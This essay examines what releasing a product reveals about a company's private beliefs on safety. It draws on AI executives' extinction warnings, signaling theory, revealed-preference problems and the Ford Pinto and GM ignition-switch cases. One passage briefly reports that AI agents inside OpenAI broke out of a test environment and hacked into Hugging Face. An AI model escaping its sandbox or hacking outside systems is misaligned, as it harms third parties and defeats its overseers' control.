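# What a company's decision to release a product reveals about its private beliefs on safety

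## The question and the terms it needs

A company that sells a car, a medicine or an AI model usually knows more about the product's dangers than customers, regulators or neighbors do. Its staff design the product, run most of the tests and read the complaints. Outsiders see little of this information, so they infer what the company's managers believe from what the company does. Investors do this when executives sell shares in their own company, and juries do it when a manufacturer has kept a defective part in production. People now often argue the same way about AI developers, because some of their leaders say the technology could cause a catastrophe while their companies keep releasing new models.

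### Two arguments from the same fact

People take the release of a product as grounds for either trust or distrust. The argument for trust is that a company that sold something dangerous would face lawsuits and lose customers, and its managers know this, so if they release a product they must think it safe enough. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports on an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put forward most of these premises. Huang said that companies shouldn't ship a product that isn't ready, that nobody is pushing the AI labs to ship untested products, and that companies that ship unsafe ones face civil and possibly criminal liability. He was telling the labs what they ought to do, and did not conclude that whatever they have released is safe. But someone who accepts his premises and thinks the labs' managers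 are sensible would need little more to reach that conclusion.

The other attitude is suspicion that executives who warn of catastrophe and keep releasing models cannot mean what they say. The usual target is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a figure repeated in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote of Amodei, "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun saw only two explanations. Either Amodei is "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he has a "huge superiority complex" and trusts only himself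 with the technology. LeCun's complaint is about Amodei working on AI at all, which includes releasing it.

Amodei is not alone in making such statements. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, as Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out. The suspicion reached a far larger public in September 2026. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives"; Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%; and days later Amodei published an essay asking labs and governments to cooperate in pacing the technology. US Vice President JD Vance answered, "If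 you're building Frankenstein, stop" (Times of Oman, *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026).

Trusting and suspicious observers both assume that people do not knowingly release a dangerous product. If so, a release shows that the managers think the product is safe. This reassures the trusting observer, while the suspicious one recalls that the managers have publicly said otherwise and concludes that they were lying. Neither conclusion follows if the assumption is false, and LeCun's own list allows several ways it could be. A morally corrupt executive may fully believe in the danger and be willing to expose other people to it. An executive with a superiority complex may believe in it and think that rivals would handle it worse. LeCun also called Amodei "deluded", The Decoder reports, and a deluded executive would sincerely believe his own warnings.

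Other critics do not infer bad faith. Vance said in the same interview that everyone describes Amodei as "very earnest", so for Vance the warnings are a reason to stop building. The computer scientist Cal Newport believes that the labs are nowhere near superintelligence, but *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* treats their staff as true believers whose convictions make them reckless. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but described them as desperate. Krueger said they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they want somebody to defuse the race but mostly doubt that anybody can. On this account, developers release products despite their fear because each expects the others to carry on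 regardless. More than 1,300 lab employees made a similar point about competitive pressure in a letter that Klein put to Huang, who rejected it.

Someone can also fear where a technology is heading without believing that a current product is unsafe. To convey how the warnings sound to ordinary people, Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The passengers would be right to worry about Boeing, but the head of safety could still believe that the plane at the gate was safe. Amodei's 25% is likewise an estimate of how AI as a whole will turn out, so we can't infer from it what he thinks of any particular Claude model when Anthropic releases it.

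### Why outsiders have to infer

Amodei himself has described the gap in knowledge. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he listed AI companies among the risks of AI, partly because they "have the greatest expertise on how to use those models". The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage explains in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* why outsiders find it hard to check a developer's assurances. He notes that verification fails even for a technology as narrow as the car, and cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company fitted diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it recognized an official test. An AI model has far more uses than a car, so there is more to check. An honest developer also has reasons to withhold some evidence, since publishing it could expose trade secrets,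 private data or security weaknesses.

Asking the company what it believes does not help much. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. For example, someone selling a used car can say it runs well whether or not it does. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), a study of signals between governments, explains that people cannot credibly convey what they privately know when others know that they have an incentive to bluff. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this point to AI developers, whose declarations of ethical commitment cannot on their own signal ethical intent. These declarations become evidence only if companies that make them reliably behave better than companies that do not.

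Denials have the same weakness. Fortune (2025) reported on a podcast interview in which Amodei angrily rejected the label "doomer" and the charge that he wants to control the AI industry. He may well have been telling the truth, but a cynic in his position would have said the same, so a listener learns little from the denial.

It is less clear whether warnings of danger are also cheap talk, and much of the disagreement about sincerity depends on the answer. If a warning drives away customers and invites regulation, making it goes against an executive's interests, so it deserves some belief. Huang thinks that alarm is hurting the industry, but Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction can advertise how powerful the technology is. Some observers read Hubinger's post as "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks from a sale of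 shares that could value it at $2 trillion. Others, according to Axios, read it as a communications blunder.

The blogger Scott Alexander avoids this difficulty by looking at when the warnings began. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he observes that the leaders now giving these warnings also gave them before they had AI companies or products to promote. He adds a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without a company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The timing is good evidence that the warnings did not begin as marketing, but weaker evidence of what an executive with a fortune at stake believes today about a model that did not exist when he first spoke.

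### The terms

Outsiders want to know a company's *private safety belief*, which is the probability its decision-makers actually assign to a product causing serious harm, whatever they say in public. A man selling his old car may advertise it as being in "excellent condition" while his private safety belief is that the gearbox has a one-in-three chance of failing by winter. Hubinger's figure is a senior researcher's estimate for AI in general, and the people who approve Anthropic's releases may hold a higher or lower one.

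*Release*, or deployment, means making a product available to customers or the public. AI developers also use their own models in-house, before a public release or without one, which is called *internal deployment*. Holding a model back from release does not necessarily prevent it from causing harm outside the company. In the incident that Klein and Huang discussed, AI agents inside OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

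*Revealed preference* is the method of inferring what people want or believe from what they choose. A woman who carries an umbrella under a clear sky probably expects rain, but she may think rain unlikely and want to protect a suede coat. Her choice depends on both how likely she thinks rain is and how much she would mind it, so an observer can infer the first only by knowing or assuming the second. Inferring managers' beliefs about safety from a product release similarly requires assuming that they care about the harm it might do, or at least about what that harm would cost the company. A release is evidence that managers believed the product was safe only to the extent that they would have been less likely to release it if they had believed otherwise.

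A *costly signal* is an act that is evidence because it would cost more to someone for whom the message is false. Suppose the owner of the used car invites the buyer to have any mechanic in town inspect it. The inspection takes an hour of the owner's time if the car is good, but loses the owner the sale if it is a wreck. An expensive advertising campaign doesn't qualify, because the maker of bad gearboxes pays the same for it as the maker of good ones. Quek traces the idea to the economist Michael Spence, who formalized it in 1973, and sorts the costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later and whether they depend on what the sender does afterward.

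| | Cost is fixed | Cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs, such as building a test facility | Reducible costs, which the sender recovers by keeping a promise |
| Paid later | Installment costs, such as years of outside verification | Tied hands, a penalty for breaking a promise |

Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, have applied this scheme to AI, and count a developer's public commitment to test its models as a case of tied hands. In Quek's experiments, signals in three of the four categories were more convincing than free ones only when their cost was high. In the fourth category, reducible costs, even a small cost made a signal more credible.

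Safe and unsafe firms *separate* when they act differently, which lets an observer tell them apart, and *pool* when they act alike. If restaurants with clean kitchens put in a glass wall so diners can see inside, and restaurants with dirty kitchens do not dare to, they have separated, and diners can infer from a glass wall that the kitchen is clean. If every restaurant on the street has a sign reading "fresh fish daily", they have pooled, and diners cannot use the sign to tell which ones serve fresh fish. Rosenstock calls every visible action of an AI developer a candidate signal. An action becomes an actual signal only where firms with something to hide would act differently.

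### Three acts and three kinds of harm

Releasing a product is the company action that outsiders see most often. They usually don't see the products that managers thought were too dangerous to sell, and without those for comparison, it is hard to tell how strict the managers were when they decided what to release.

Insuring a product involves two parties, who may believe different things. An insurer that offers cover cheaply presumably expects few claims. One that adds an *exclusion*, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy, may expect many claims of that kind, or may not know how to price them. The buyer's motives are harder to infer. A householder with flood insurance may fear floods, or may have it only because a mortgage lender requires it.

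Accepting liability means agreeing to pay for harm, for instance through a warranty or an *indemnity*, which is a promise to pay another party's losses from a stated cause. A roofer who promises to repair any leak for ten years pays nothing up front, but he will lose a lot of money later if his roofs leak, and he knows better than anyone whether they do. This is why, when a company calls its product safe, critics challenge the company to accept liability for it.

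The roofer's promise covers only leaks, so it is no evidence about whether a slate will fall on a passerby's head. Any of the three acts may be good evidence about one kind of harm and no evidence about another. Harm to customers falls on people who chose the product, can complain about it and can buy elsewhere next time. Harm to third parties falls on those who never dealt with the company, such as a cyclist hit by a car with bad brakes, or Hugging Face in the OpenAI incident. Harm to society at large is spread so widely that any single victim's claim would reflect only a small part of it. The Volkswagen diesels did most of their damage to society at large. They drove well for their owners, and Volkswagen could have sincerely guaranteed the engines while the exhaust polluted everybody's air.

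The two arguments about AI executives tend not to keep these kinds separate. Lawsuits and lost customers, which are supposed to keep a company honest, arise mostly from harm to customers and identifiable third parties, but the executives' gravest warnings are about society at large. A developer could believe that a chatbot is safe for the people who pay for it and that the technology is dangerous for everyone, and its conduct toward customers would give no evidence of the second belief.

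The law determines how much of the harm a company must pay for. *Strict liability* makes a party pay for harm however careful it was. The keeper of a tiger, for example, pays for a mauling even if the cage was a good one. Under this rule, the more dangerous managers think a product is, the more they expect its release to cost. *Negligence* makes a party pay only if it took too little care. A driver who skids on invisible ice at a sensible speed may owe an injured pedestrian nothing. Under a negligence rule, managers who are confident in their testing records might therefore release a product they privately think is dangerous, because they expect to win in court. The law on defective products combines the two rules, and the mix varies from place to place.

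*Limited liability* is the rule that shareholders can lose their investment but not their other property. Someone who invested $1,000 in a chemical company that poisons a river can lose the $1,000 but not their house. The company still owes whatever a court awards, but it can pay only with the assets it has. Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company, shareholders lose nothing from further damage.

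## What the decision to release a product can show

### The highest risk a release allows

Managers deciding whether to release a product weigh what the company would gain against what it might lose. Let B be the gain, p the probability of serious harm as the managers see it, and L the loss the company itself would bear if the harm happened. L includes damages, recalls and lost customers, and can never exceed the assets the company has. If the managers care only about the company's own gains and losses, a release is worth B minus p times L to them on average, and holding back is worth nothing. They release when B is greater than p times L, which is the same as saying that

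p < B/L.

An outsider who sees a release and can estimate B and L therefore learns that the managers put the probability of harm below B/L. If the company stood to gain $1 billion (B) and lose $20 billion (L), they put it below 5%. They may have thought it was one in a million, or as high as 4%, since the expected loss would then be $800 million and the release would still bring an expected profit of $200 million. But a company that released 25 products, each with a 4% chance of disaster, would cause one disaster on average, and few of its customers would consider those products safe.

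The bound on p is loosest for the products that earn the most. If the gain were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the release would show only that p was below 50%. If the gain were larger than the loss, the release would show nothing about p, since managers would come out ahead even if they were certain of the harm. If the gain were only $10 million, the release would show that p was below 0.05%. L also excludes other people's losses. If the harm to everyone came to $200 billion, a 4% chance of it would be an expected harm of $8 billion, but the managers in the example would count only $800 million of that and release the product.

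B and L must be the gain and loss that the decision-makers had in mind, which may differ from the company's. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) note in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, a study of large American companies, that managers who own little of their company's stock may break the law to enrich themselves even when it costs the company more than it brings in. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch this year, and who will have retired before the lawsuits arrive, also has a large personal gain and a small personal loss. The reverse is true for a manager whose career would end if the product killed one person. Managers may also reason that a rival would sell something just as dangerous anyway, and count only the risk that their own product adds.

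Even a tight bound applies only to the managers' beliefs about the risk, not to the risk itself. If their tests missed a defect, they could sincerely put the risk at one in a million and release a lethal product.

### How far a release should move an observer

Outsiders often have no good figures for B and L. They can instead estimate how often companies would release a product they believed safe, and how often they would release one they believed unsafe. They can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much a release should change their estimate of the probability that the company believed its product safe. "Safe" needs a definition, such as that the managers put the probability of serious harm below 1%.

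Suppose 80 of 100 companies believe their products are safe and 20 do not. An observer who cannot tell them apart starts with an 80% probability that any one of them is confident. If 95% of the confident companies release their products (ordinary business reasons stop the rest) and 60% of the worried ones do, there will be 76 releases by confident companies and 12 by worried ones. Confident companies then account for 76 of the 88 releases, so seeing a release should raise the observer's probability from 80% to about 86%. The likelihood ratio is 95 to 60, or about 1.6, whereas a ratio of 1 would have left the probability unchanged.

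A company's unlimited promise to pay for any harm might be an act that 60% of confident companies would perform but only 6% of worried ones. Among 100 companies, 80 of them confident, about 48 confident companies and one worried company would make the promise. An observer who saw a company make it should therefore go from 80% to about 98% sure that the company is confident. Confident companies are less likely to make the promise than to release the product, but the promise is still far better evidence because worried companies so rarely make it.

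The same likelihoods give different results for observers who start with different opinions:

| Starting probability that the company believes its product safe | After a release | After holding back | After the costly promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 3% | 71% |
| 50% | 61% | 11% | 91% |
| 80% | 86% | 33% | 98% |

Someone who distrusts a company at the start will still distrust it after a release. A long series of releases does not settle the matter either, because the releases are not independent. Managers who were willing to release one product despite their worries will probably release the next for the same reasons, so the tenth release adds very little to the evidence from the first. Ten releases with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 each would have a combined ratio of about 100 only if they were independent.

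The 95% and 60% are invented for illustration. In practice, the second figure depends on the bound p < B/L, because a worried company releases its product whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss. In an industry where gains are large and companies bear little of the harm, nearly all worried companies will release, so safe and unsafe firms will act alike. Where companies bear much of the harm, more of the worried ones hold back, and a release is better evidence that a company believes its product is safe.

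### Beliefs, values and the identification problem

The bound lets an outsider infer p from a choice only because it assumes B and L are known. Inferring beliefs from choices without knowing the person's values is an old problem in decision theory. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage hoped to measure people's beliefs by watching how they bet. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that when a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, an observer can represent them with one scale of values and one set of probabilities, and the probabilities appear to be unique.

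They are unique only if a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows why in a line of algebra. Let p be the probability someone gives to an event and u the value they put on an outcome if it occurs. Choices depend on the product of the two, and for any other probability q above zero,

p × u = q × (p/q × u).

An observer can therefore replace the probability a manager believes with almost any other, rescale the values the manager places on the outcomes, and predict the same choices. Suppose three managers are considering the same product. One thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster and minds it as much as a loss of $100 billion. Another thinks the chance is 5% and minds it as much as a loss of $20 billion, and the third thinks it is 50% and minds it as much as a loss of $2 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion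 for each of them, so all three release the product if it would earn more than that and hold it back if it would earn less. An outsider who saw their decisions at every possible level of profit still couldn't tell which manager thinks the chance of disaster is 50%.

People value money differently depending on what happens. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a political expert who believes that a certain candidate will win an election and thinks his victory would ruin her country, so much so that she wouldn't care about any money she received if he won. She has no reason to bet on the outcome she expects. Someone who read her bets as a forecast would conclude that the candidate was going to lose.

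Another of the article's cases comes from letters between Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann. A Mr. Smith, whom Baccelli makes a surgeon, has a wife who needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In one version, he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Money would keep its full value to him if she lived, but her death would make him so cautious that a sum would be worth only its square root. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event that has a one in ten chance and can happen only if she lives than bet on her death, because a tenth of 100 is 10 and half the square root of 100 is 5. For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death, because a tenth of 9 is 0.9 and half the square root of 9 is 1.5. His beliefs are the same in both cases, but if his wife inferred them from his bets, she would conclude that he thought her death less likely than the other event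 when the prize was $100 and more likely when it was $9.

Ramsey tried to avoid this by starting from what he called an ethically neutral event, one that the person does not care about apart from the bet, such as a coin toss. A catastrophe caused by one's own product is far from neutral. An executive who keeps shares in his company while warning of human extinction is in much the same position as the political expert. The shares can pay him only if people survive, so he has reason to keep them whatever probability he gives to extinction.

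### Why release proves neither confidence nor insincerity

The trusting argument and the suspicious argument both rely on the premise that people do not knowingly release a dangerous product. Whether people would do so depends on how large they think the benefits are and how much they care about the harm.

For technologies that people expect to transform society, the formula needs a small change, because much of the hoped-for benefit will arrive only if things go well. Let G be the value of the good outcome and D the badness of the disaster, both compared with holding back and both as the decision-maker sees them. Going ahead is then worthwhile if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × D, or

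p < G/(G + D).

If someone thinks the disaster would be five times as bad as the good outcome would be good, they should go ahead at any risk of disaster below one in six. At Amodei's 25%, going ahead makes sense to anyone who thinks the good outcome is more than a third as good as the disaster is bad. A person who expects AI to cure most diseases might well think that. The 25% is not about any one release, but a calculation like this could lead a person to build AI while sincerely afraid of it. The calculation does not make the decision acceptable to anyone else, because it uses the decision-maker's own values. The people who would suffer the disaster might value the good outcome less and consider the disaster worse. Coxon's charge that the labs are "gambling with our lives" could therefore be true even of executives who sincerely believe their own warnings.

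Some critics infer a company's values instead of its beliefs, and argue that a company that releases a dangerous product must not care about its victims. This inference assumes that the company knew the product was dangerous. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. His choice doesn't show that he likes wasabi by the spoonful. Managers who release a harmful product may likewise have misjudged how dangerous it was.

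Economists have made the same kind of mistake with far simpler choices. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters took as a sign that people like fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, worked out what six types of proposer would offer, combining two sets of values (selfish and fair-minded) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two selfish types who think a lower offer is too likely to be refused. An even split therefore doesn't show that a proposer values fairness, even in a laboratory where observers know all the rules and payoffs. A product launch should be harder to interpret because observers don't have that information.

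The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that the problem with such inferences is serious enough that economists should give up the notion of revealed preference altogether. Outsiders who judge companies can hardly ignore what companies choose, but they can state what they are assuming about a company's values whenever they draw a conclusion about its beliefs.

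### Ways to separate beliefs from values

One remedy is to add hypothetical choices to the real ones. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplement a person's actual preferences with those the person would have if the probabilities were known. If a manager says what she would do about a product with a known 10% chance of disaster, her answer shows how much she minds disasters, and her actual decisions then show how likely she thinks a disaster is with the actual product. Manski recommends asking people directly for their probabilities, as economists have done in surveys since the early 1990s on subjects such as job loss and future income.

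Both remedies depend on honest answers. A worker has little reason to give a misleading survey answer about his chance of losing his job, but an executive has plenty of reason to mislead if a regulator or jury might see the answer. So outsiders who turn to these methods because observed choices are weak evidence end up relying on statements that executives could make whether or not they believed them.

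The economist Drèze still relies on observable choices, but looks for situations in which the odds change. His example is a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. An observer cannot use the sailor's bets on the outcome to separate how likely he thinks he is to lose the mast from how much he would mind losing it. But the sailor could take on a volunteer crew, which would make losing the mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast before deciding. His preferences among these options help to separate the two. Drèze concedes that the conditions for separating them completely do not hold in many, perhaps most, situations.

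Suppose a company pays $100 million for a safeguard that it thinks will cut the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. The purchase makes sense only if avoiding the disaster is worth at least $20 billion to the company, since half a percent of $20 billion is $100 million. If the company then releases the product for a gain of $1 billion, an outsider has some basis for concluding that it puts the risk of disaster at no more than 5%, without having to guess at L, the company's loss from a disaster. A company that refuses to buy the same safeguard shows that it values avoiding the disaster at less than $20 billion, or doubts that the safeguard works. Outsiders will rarely know how much the managers expected a safeguard to achieve, but they can learn more from spending on safety, and from changes of plan after a bad test result, than from the release alone.

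According to Baccelli's later article, the view in most of the literature is that choices can identify a person's beliefs only when that person can influence the events in question. Baccelli argues that such influence is not strictly necessary, and that the whole problem is less severe for people who do not follow the standard rule of maximizing expected value. This dispute matters less for product safety than in theory, because managers nearly always have some influence over how dangerous their products are.

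### When holding back says more

Of the 100 companies in the earlier example, 12 hold their products back: four confident ones and eight worried ones. An observer who was 80% sure that a company was confident should therefore drop to 33% on learning that it has held back. That is a change of 47 points, compared with six for a release. Companies seldom give up the profits from a product they trust, so a company that holds one back is probably worried about it. Holding back also puts a lower bound on the managers' estimate of the risk. If a company gives up $1 billion to avoid a possible loss of $20 billion, its managers put the probability of harm at 5% or more.

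Withholding a product is also evidence about a company's character. A company that has given up large profits over a danger is less likely than others to release a product it fears, so its later releases are stronger evidence that it believes its products are safe. If an observer concludes from such a record that the company would release a product it worried about only 20% of the time instead of 60%, its next release should raise the observer's probability that it believes the product is safe from 80% to 95%, instead of to 86%.

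This inference depends on the company having given something up by holding back. CSET cautions that commercial actors may see the costs of a signal differently from governments. If customers don't want a product, B is close to zero and its maker will shelve it however safe it seems. An AI developer may lack the computing capacity to serve a new model to millions of people, in which case it loses nothing by announcing a delay on safety grounds. Suppose such a shortage stops 30% of companies from releasing, whatever they believe. About 27 of the 80 confident companies and 12 of the 20 worried ones will now hold back, so when an observer sees a company hold back, the probability they assign to its being confident should fall only to about 70%.

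A company can even profit from withholding a model, because calling it too dangerous to sell advertises its power. Rosenstock proposes judging any signal by how hard it is to send without doing what it stands for. A company can easily say a model is too dangerous when the product was never ready. Its later behavior can help outsiders tell whether danger was the real reason. If it was, the company should release the model once it has fixed the problem it described, and hold it back until then, even if new computing capacity arrives or a rival releases something similar.

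### Why scandals do not show how often it happens

The 60% in the Bayesian example is the figure that matters most, but historical cases cannot establish it. Some well-known cases involve companies that sold products their own staff had warned about. These cases show that some companies release products despite knowing of a danger, so release does not prove confidence in a product's safety. But the public knows of them mainly because incriminating documents surfaced, usually through a lawsuit, an investigation or a leak, so they cannot show how common such releases are.

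Two groups of companies are missing from the record. Some knew of a danger, released the product and never had their files opened, perhaps because the harm was hard to trace or didn't happen. Others knew of a danger and quietly dropped the product, which rarely makes the news. Omitting the first group makes knowing release look rarer than it is, and omitting the second makes it look like what companies usually do when they are worried. An observer would need to count both groups to estimate the 60%.

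Dyck and colleagues estimated the size of the first group for a different kind of misconduct, fraud by large public companies. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of these companies in the United States, collapsed after the Enron scandal broke in 2001. Its former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them with unusual suspicion. The researchers compared how many frauds begun before the collapse came to light at these companies and at companies with other auditors. Assuming that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than the rest, the difference shows how many frauds normally escape notice. The researchers estimate that only a third come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

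Dyck and colleagues call these figures conservative because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some cases. They measured alleged deception of investors, most of it settled out of court, so the one-third figure can't be assumed to apply to dangerous products. A similar study of product safety would need an event that opened the files of many companies at once, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous their products were. Researchers would also have to find the products that managers never released because they were worried about safety.

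The documents that surface come disproportionately from companies that wrote down their reasoning. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) presented almost 500 people eligible for jury service with cases in which a company had or had not analyzed a risk. Systematic analysis of risks and costs made participants more likely to award punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company beyond compensating its victims. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury imposed $4.8 billion in punitive damages on General Motors over burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's explicit analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. Managers who learn from such verdicts may stop writing down their estimates. A company with incriminating files may therefore have been no more reckless than a rival with none, and may have thought harder about the danger.

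## Vehicles sold with known defects

Ford, General Motors and Boeing each sold vehicles that some of their own staff had found to be defective, and people died in them. Lawsuits and investigations later uncovered extensive records at all three companies. The cases differ in who knew what. The Ford executives who approved the Pinto had seen its crash-test results. At General Motors, engineers and lawyers each understood part of a fault in an ignition switch, but for years nobody combined what they knew. Boeing employees kept information about the 737 MAX from the officials who were deciding how pilots should train for it.

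### The Ford Pinto

Ford set out in 1968 to build the Pinto, a car that would weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The stylists worked ahead of the engineers, and their design put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a rear impact. In May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and disfigured her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld that result in 1981.

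According to the appeals court's opinion, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (Tamura, 1981), Ford knew from its own tests that an impact at 21 miles per hour punctured the tank. Vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31 miles per hour. A nylon liner for the tank would have cost $5.25 to $8, and for $15.30 Ford could have made changes that protected the tank in collisions at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The test results went up the chain of command to the executives who approved the car, including Lee Iacocca, who had conceived it.

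In April 1971, several months before Ford built Gray's car, two vice presidents attended a meeting about a proposed federal standard for fuel systems. A report presented there recommended waiting from 1974 to 1976 to add tank liners or shields, at $4 to $8 per car, which would save $20.9 million. The court thought it reasonable to infer that Ford had put off the fix to increase its profits. The delay was a calculated trade-off, but it does not show how many deaths the managers expected. If they valued a life at $200,000, as a Ford memo did two years later, the delay would have looked worthwhile whether they expected it to cause five deaths or a hundred.

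The court's account has two weaknesses. Appeals courts resolve conflicts in the evidence in favor of whoever won at trial. The main witness, Harley Copp, was also a former Ford executive who said the company had forced him out for speaking up about safety, while Ford attributed his departure to absences and poor work. But Copp's successor as head of crash testing also admitted that the results had gone to his superiors, and the April 1971 report came from Ford itself.

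Most people associate the Pinto with a different document. In 1973, two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, compared the costs and benefits of a design change to prevent fuel leaks. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) printed their figures:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
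| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Vehicles to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The benefits come to about $49.5 million, a little over a third of the cost. The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that many readers had misread the memo as a decision by Ford to let Pinto owners burn because that was cheaper than an $11 repair. Grush and Saunby wrote it for the federal auto safety regulator, NHTSA, about a proposed rule on leaks when a car rolls over, a different hazard from a rear-end collision. Even the heading in Mother Jones mentions the rollover test. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales for the whole American market, and $200,000 was close to NHTSA's own estimate of what a death cost society. So the memo dealt with H, the harm to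 everyone, rather than L, the part Ford would have to pay. It also came three years after the Pinto went on sale, too late to have influenced the decision to release it.

Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, objects that the memo's value of $200,000 per life reflects what courts typically awarded a victim's estate, which is far less than what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation now bases its rules on what people will pay, and Viscusi gives its figure as $9.1 million per life, or roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices. Using Grush and Saunby's other numbers, the benefits of the design change would have exceeded its cost at any value above about $690,000 per life.

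Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) collects his statistics. The Pinto's overall death rate was 9% below the subcompact average in 1975 and 5% below it in 1976, and its rate of fatal accidents involving fire was about the same as that of other small cars. In a separate Ford analysis, its rate of fatal rear-end collisions with fire was about a fifth higher than that of the comparison cars, although Schwartz cautioned against drawing much from this. Some buyers will almost certainly die in any model that sells a million cars, so "safe" has to mean safe compared with something. On these figures, an executive could have believed, correctly, that the Pinto was about as safe as its rivals while knowing that its tank did badly in one kind of crash.

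Schwartz's correction refutes the story that Ford put a dollar value on its customers' deaths before selling them the Pinto. It does not affect the evidence that senior executives had seen the test results, could have made cheap fixes and chose to wait. In 1978, as NHTSA was preparing to order a recall, Ford agreed to modify about 1.4 million cars. An Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide in 1980.

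### The General Motors ignition switch

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars of the 2000s, the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and had recalled about 2.2 million by the end of March. The company hired the former federal prosecutor Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses.

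One GM engineer, Raymond DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch far weaker than the company's specification required. Other engineers knew from the start that the cars could stall, but they classed this as a customer "convenience" issue. Valukas told a Senate subcommittee that the engineers who looked into the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), one GM committee included engineers from across the vehicle so that they would notice when a problem in one system affected another. The committees instead debated whether a fix was worth the money. One manager estimated that a better switch would cost 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for machinery.

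In 2006, DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes how this misled John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's lawyers. Sprague noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 models and wondered whether someone had changed the switch. DeGiorgio told him in 2009 that nobody had. He later denied the change under oath, saying he did not remember approving it. A Wisconsin state trooper's report had also linked the switch to the airbags. GM had an electronic copy in 2007, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

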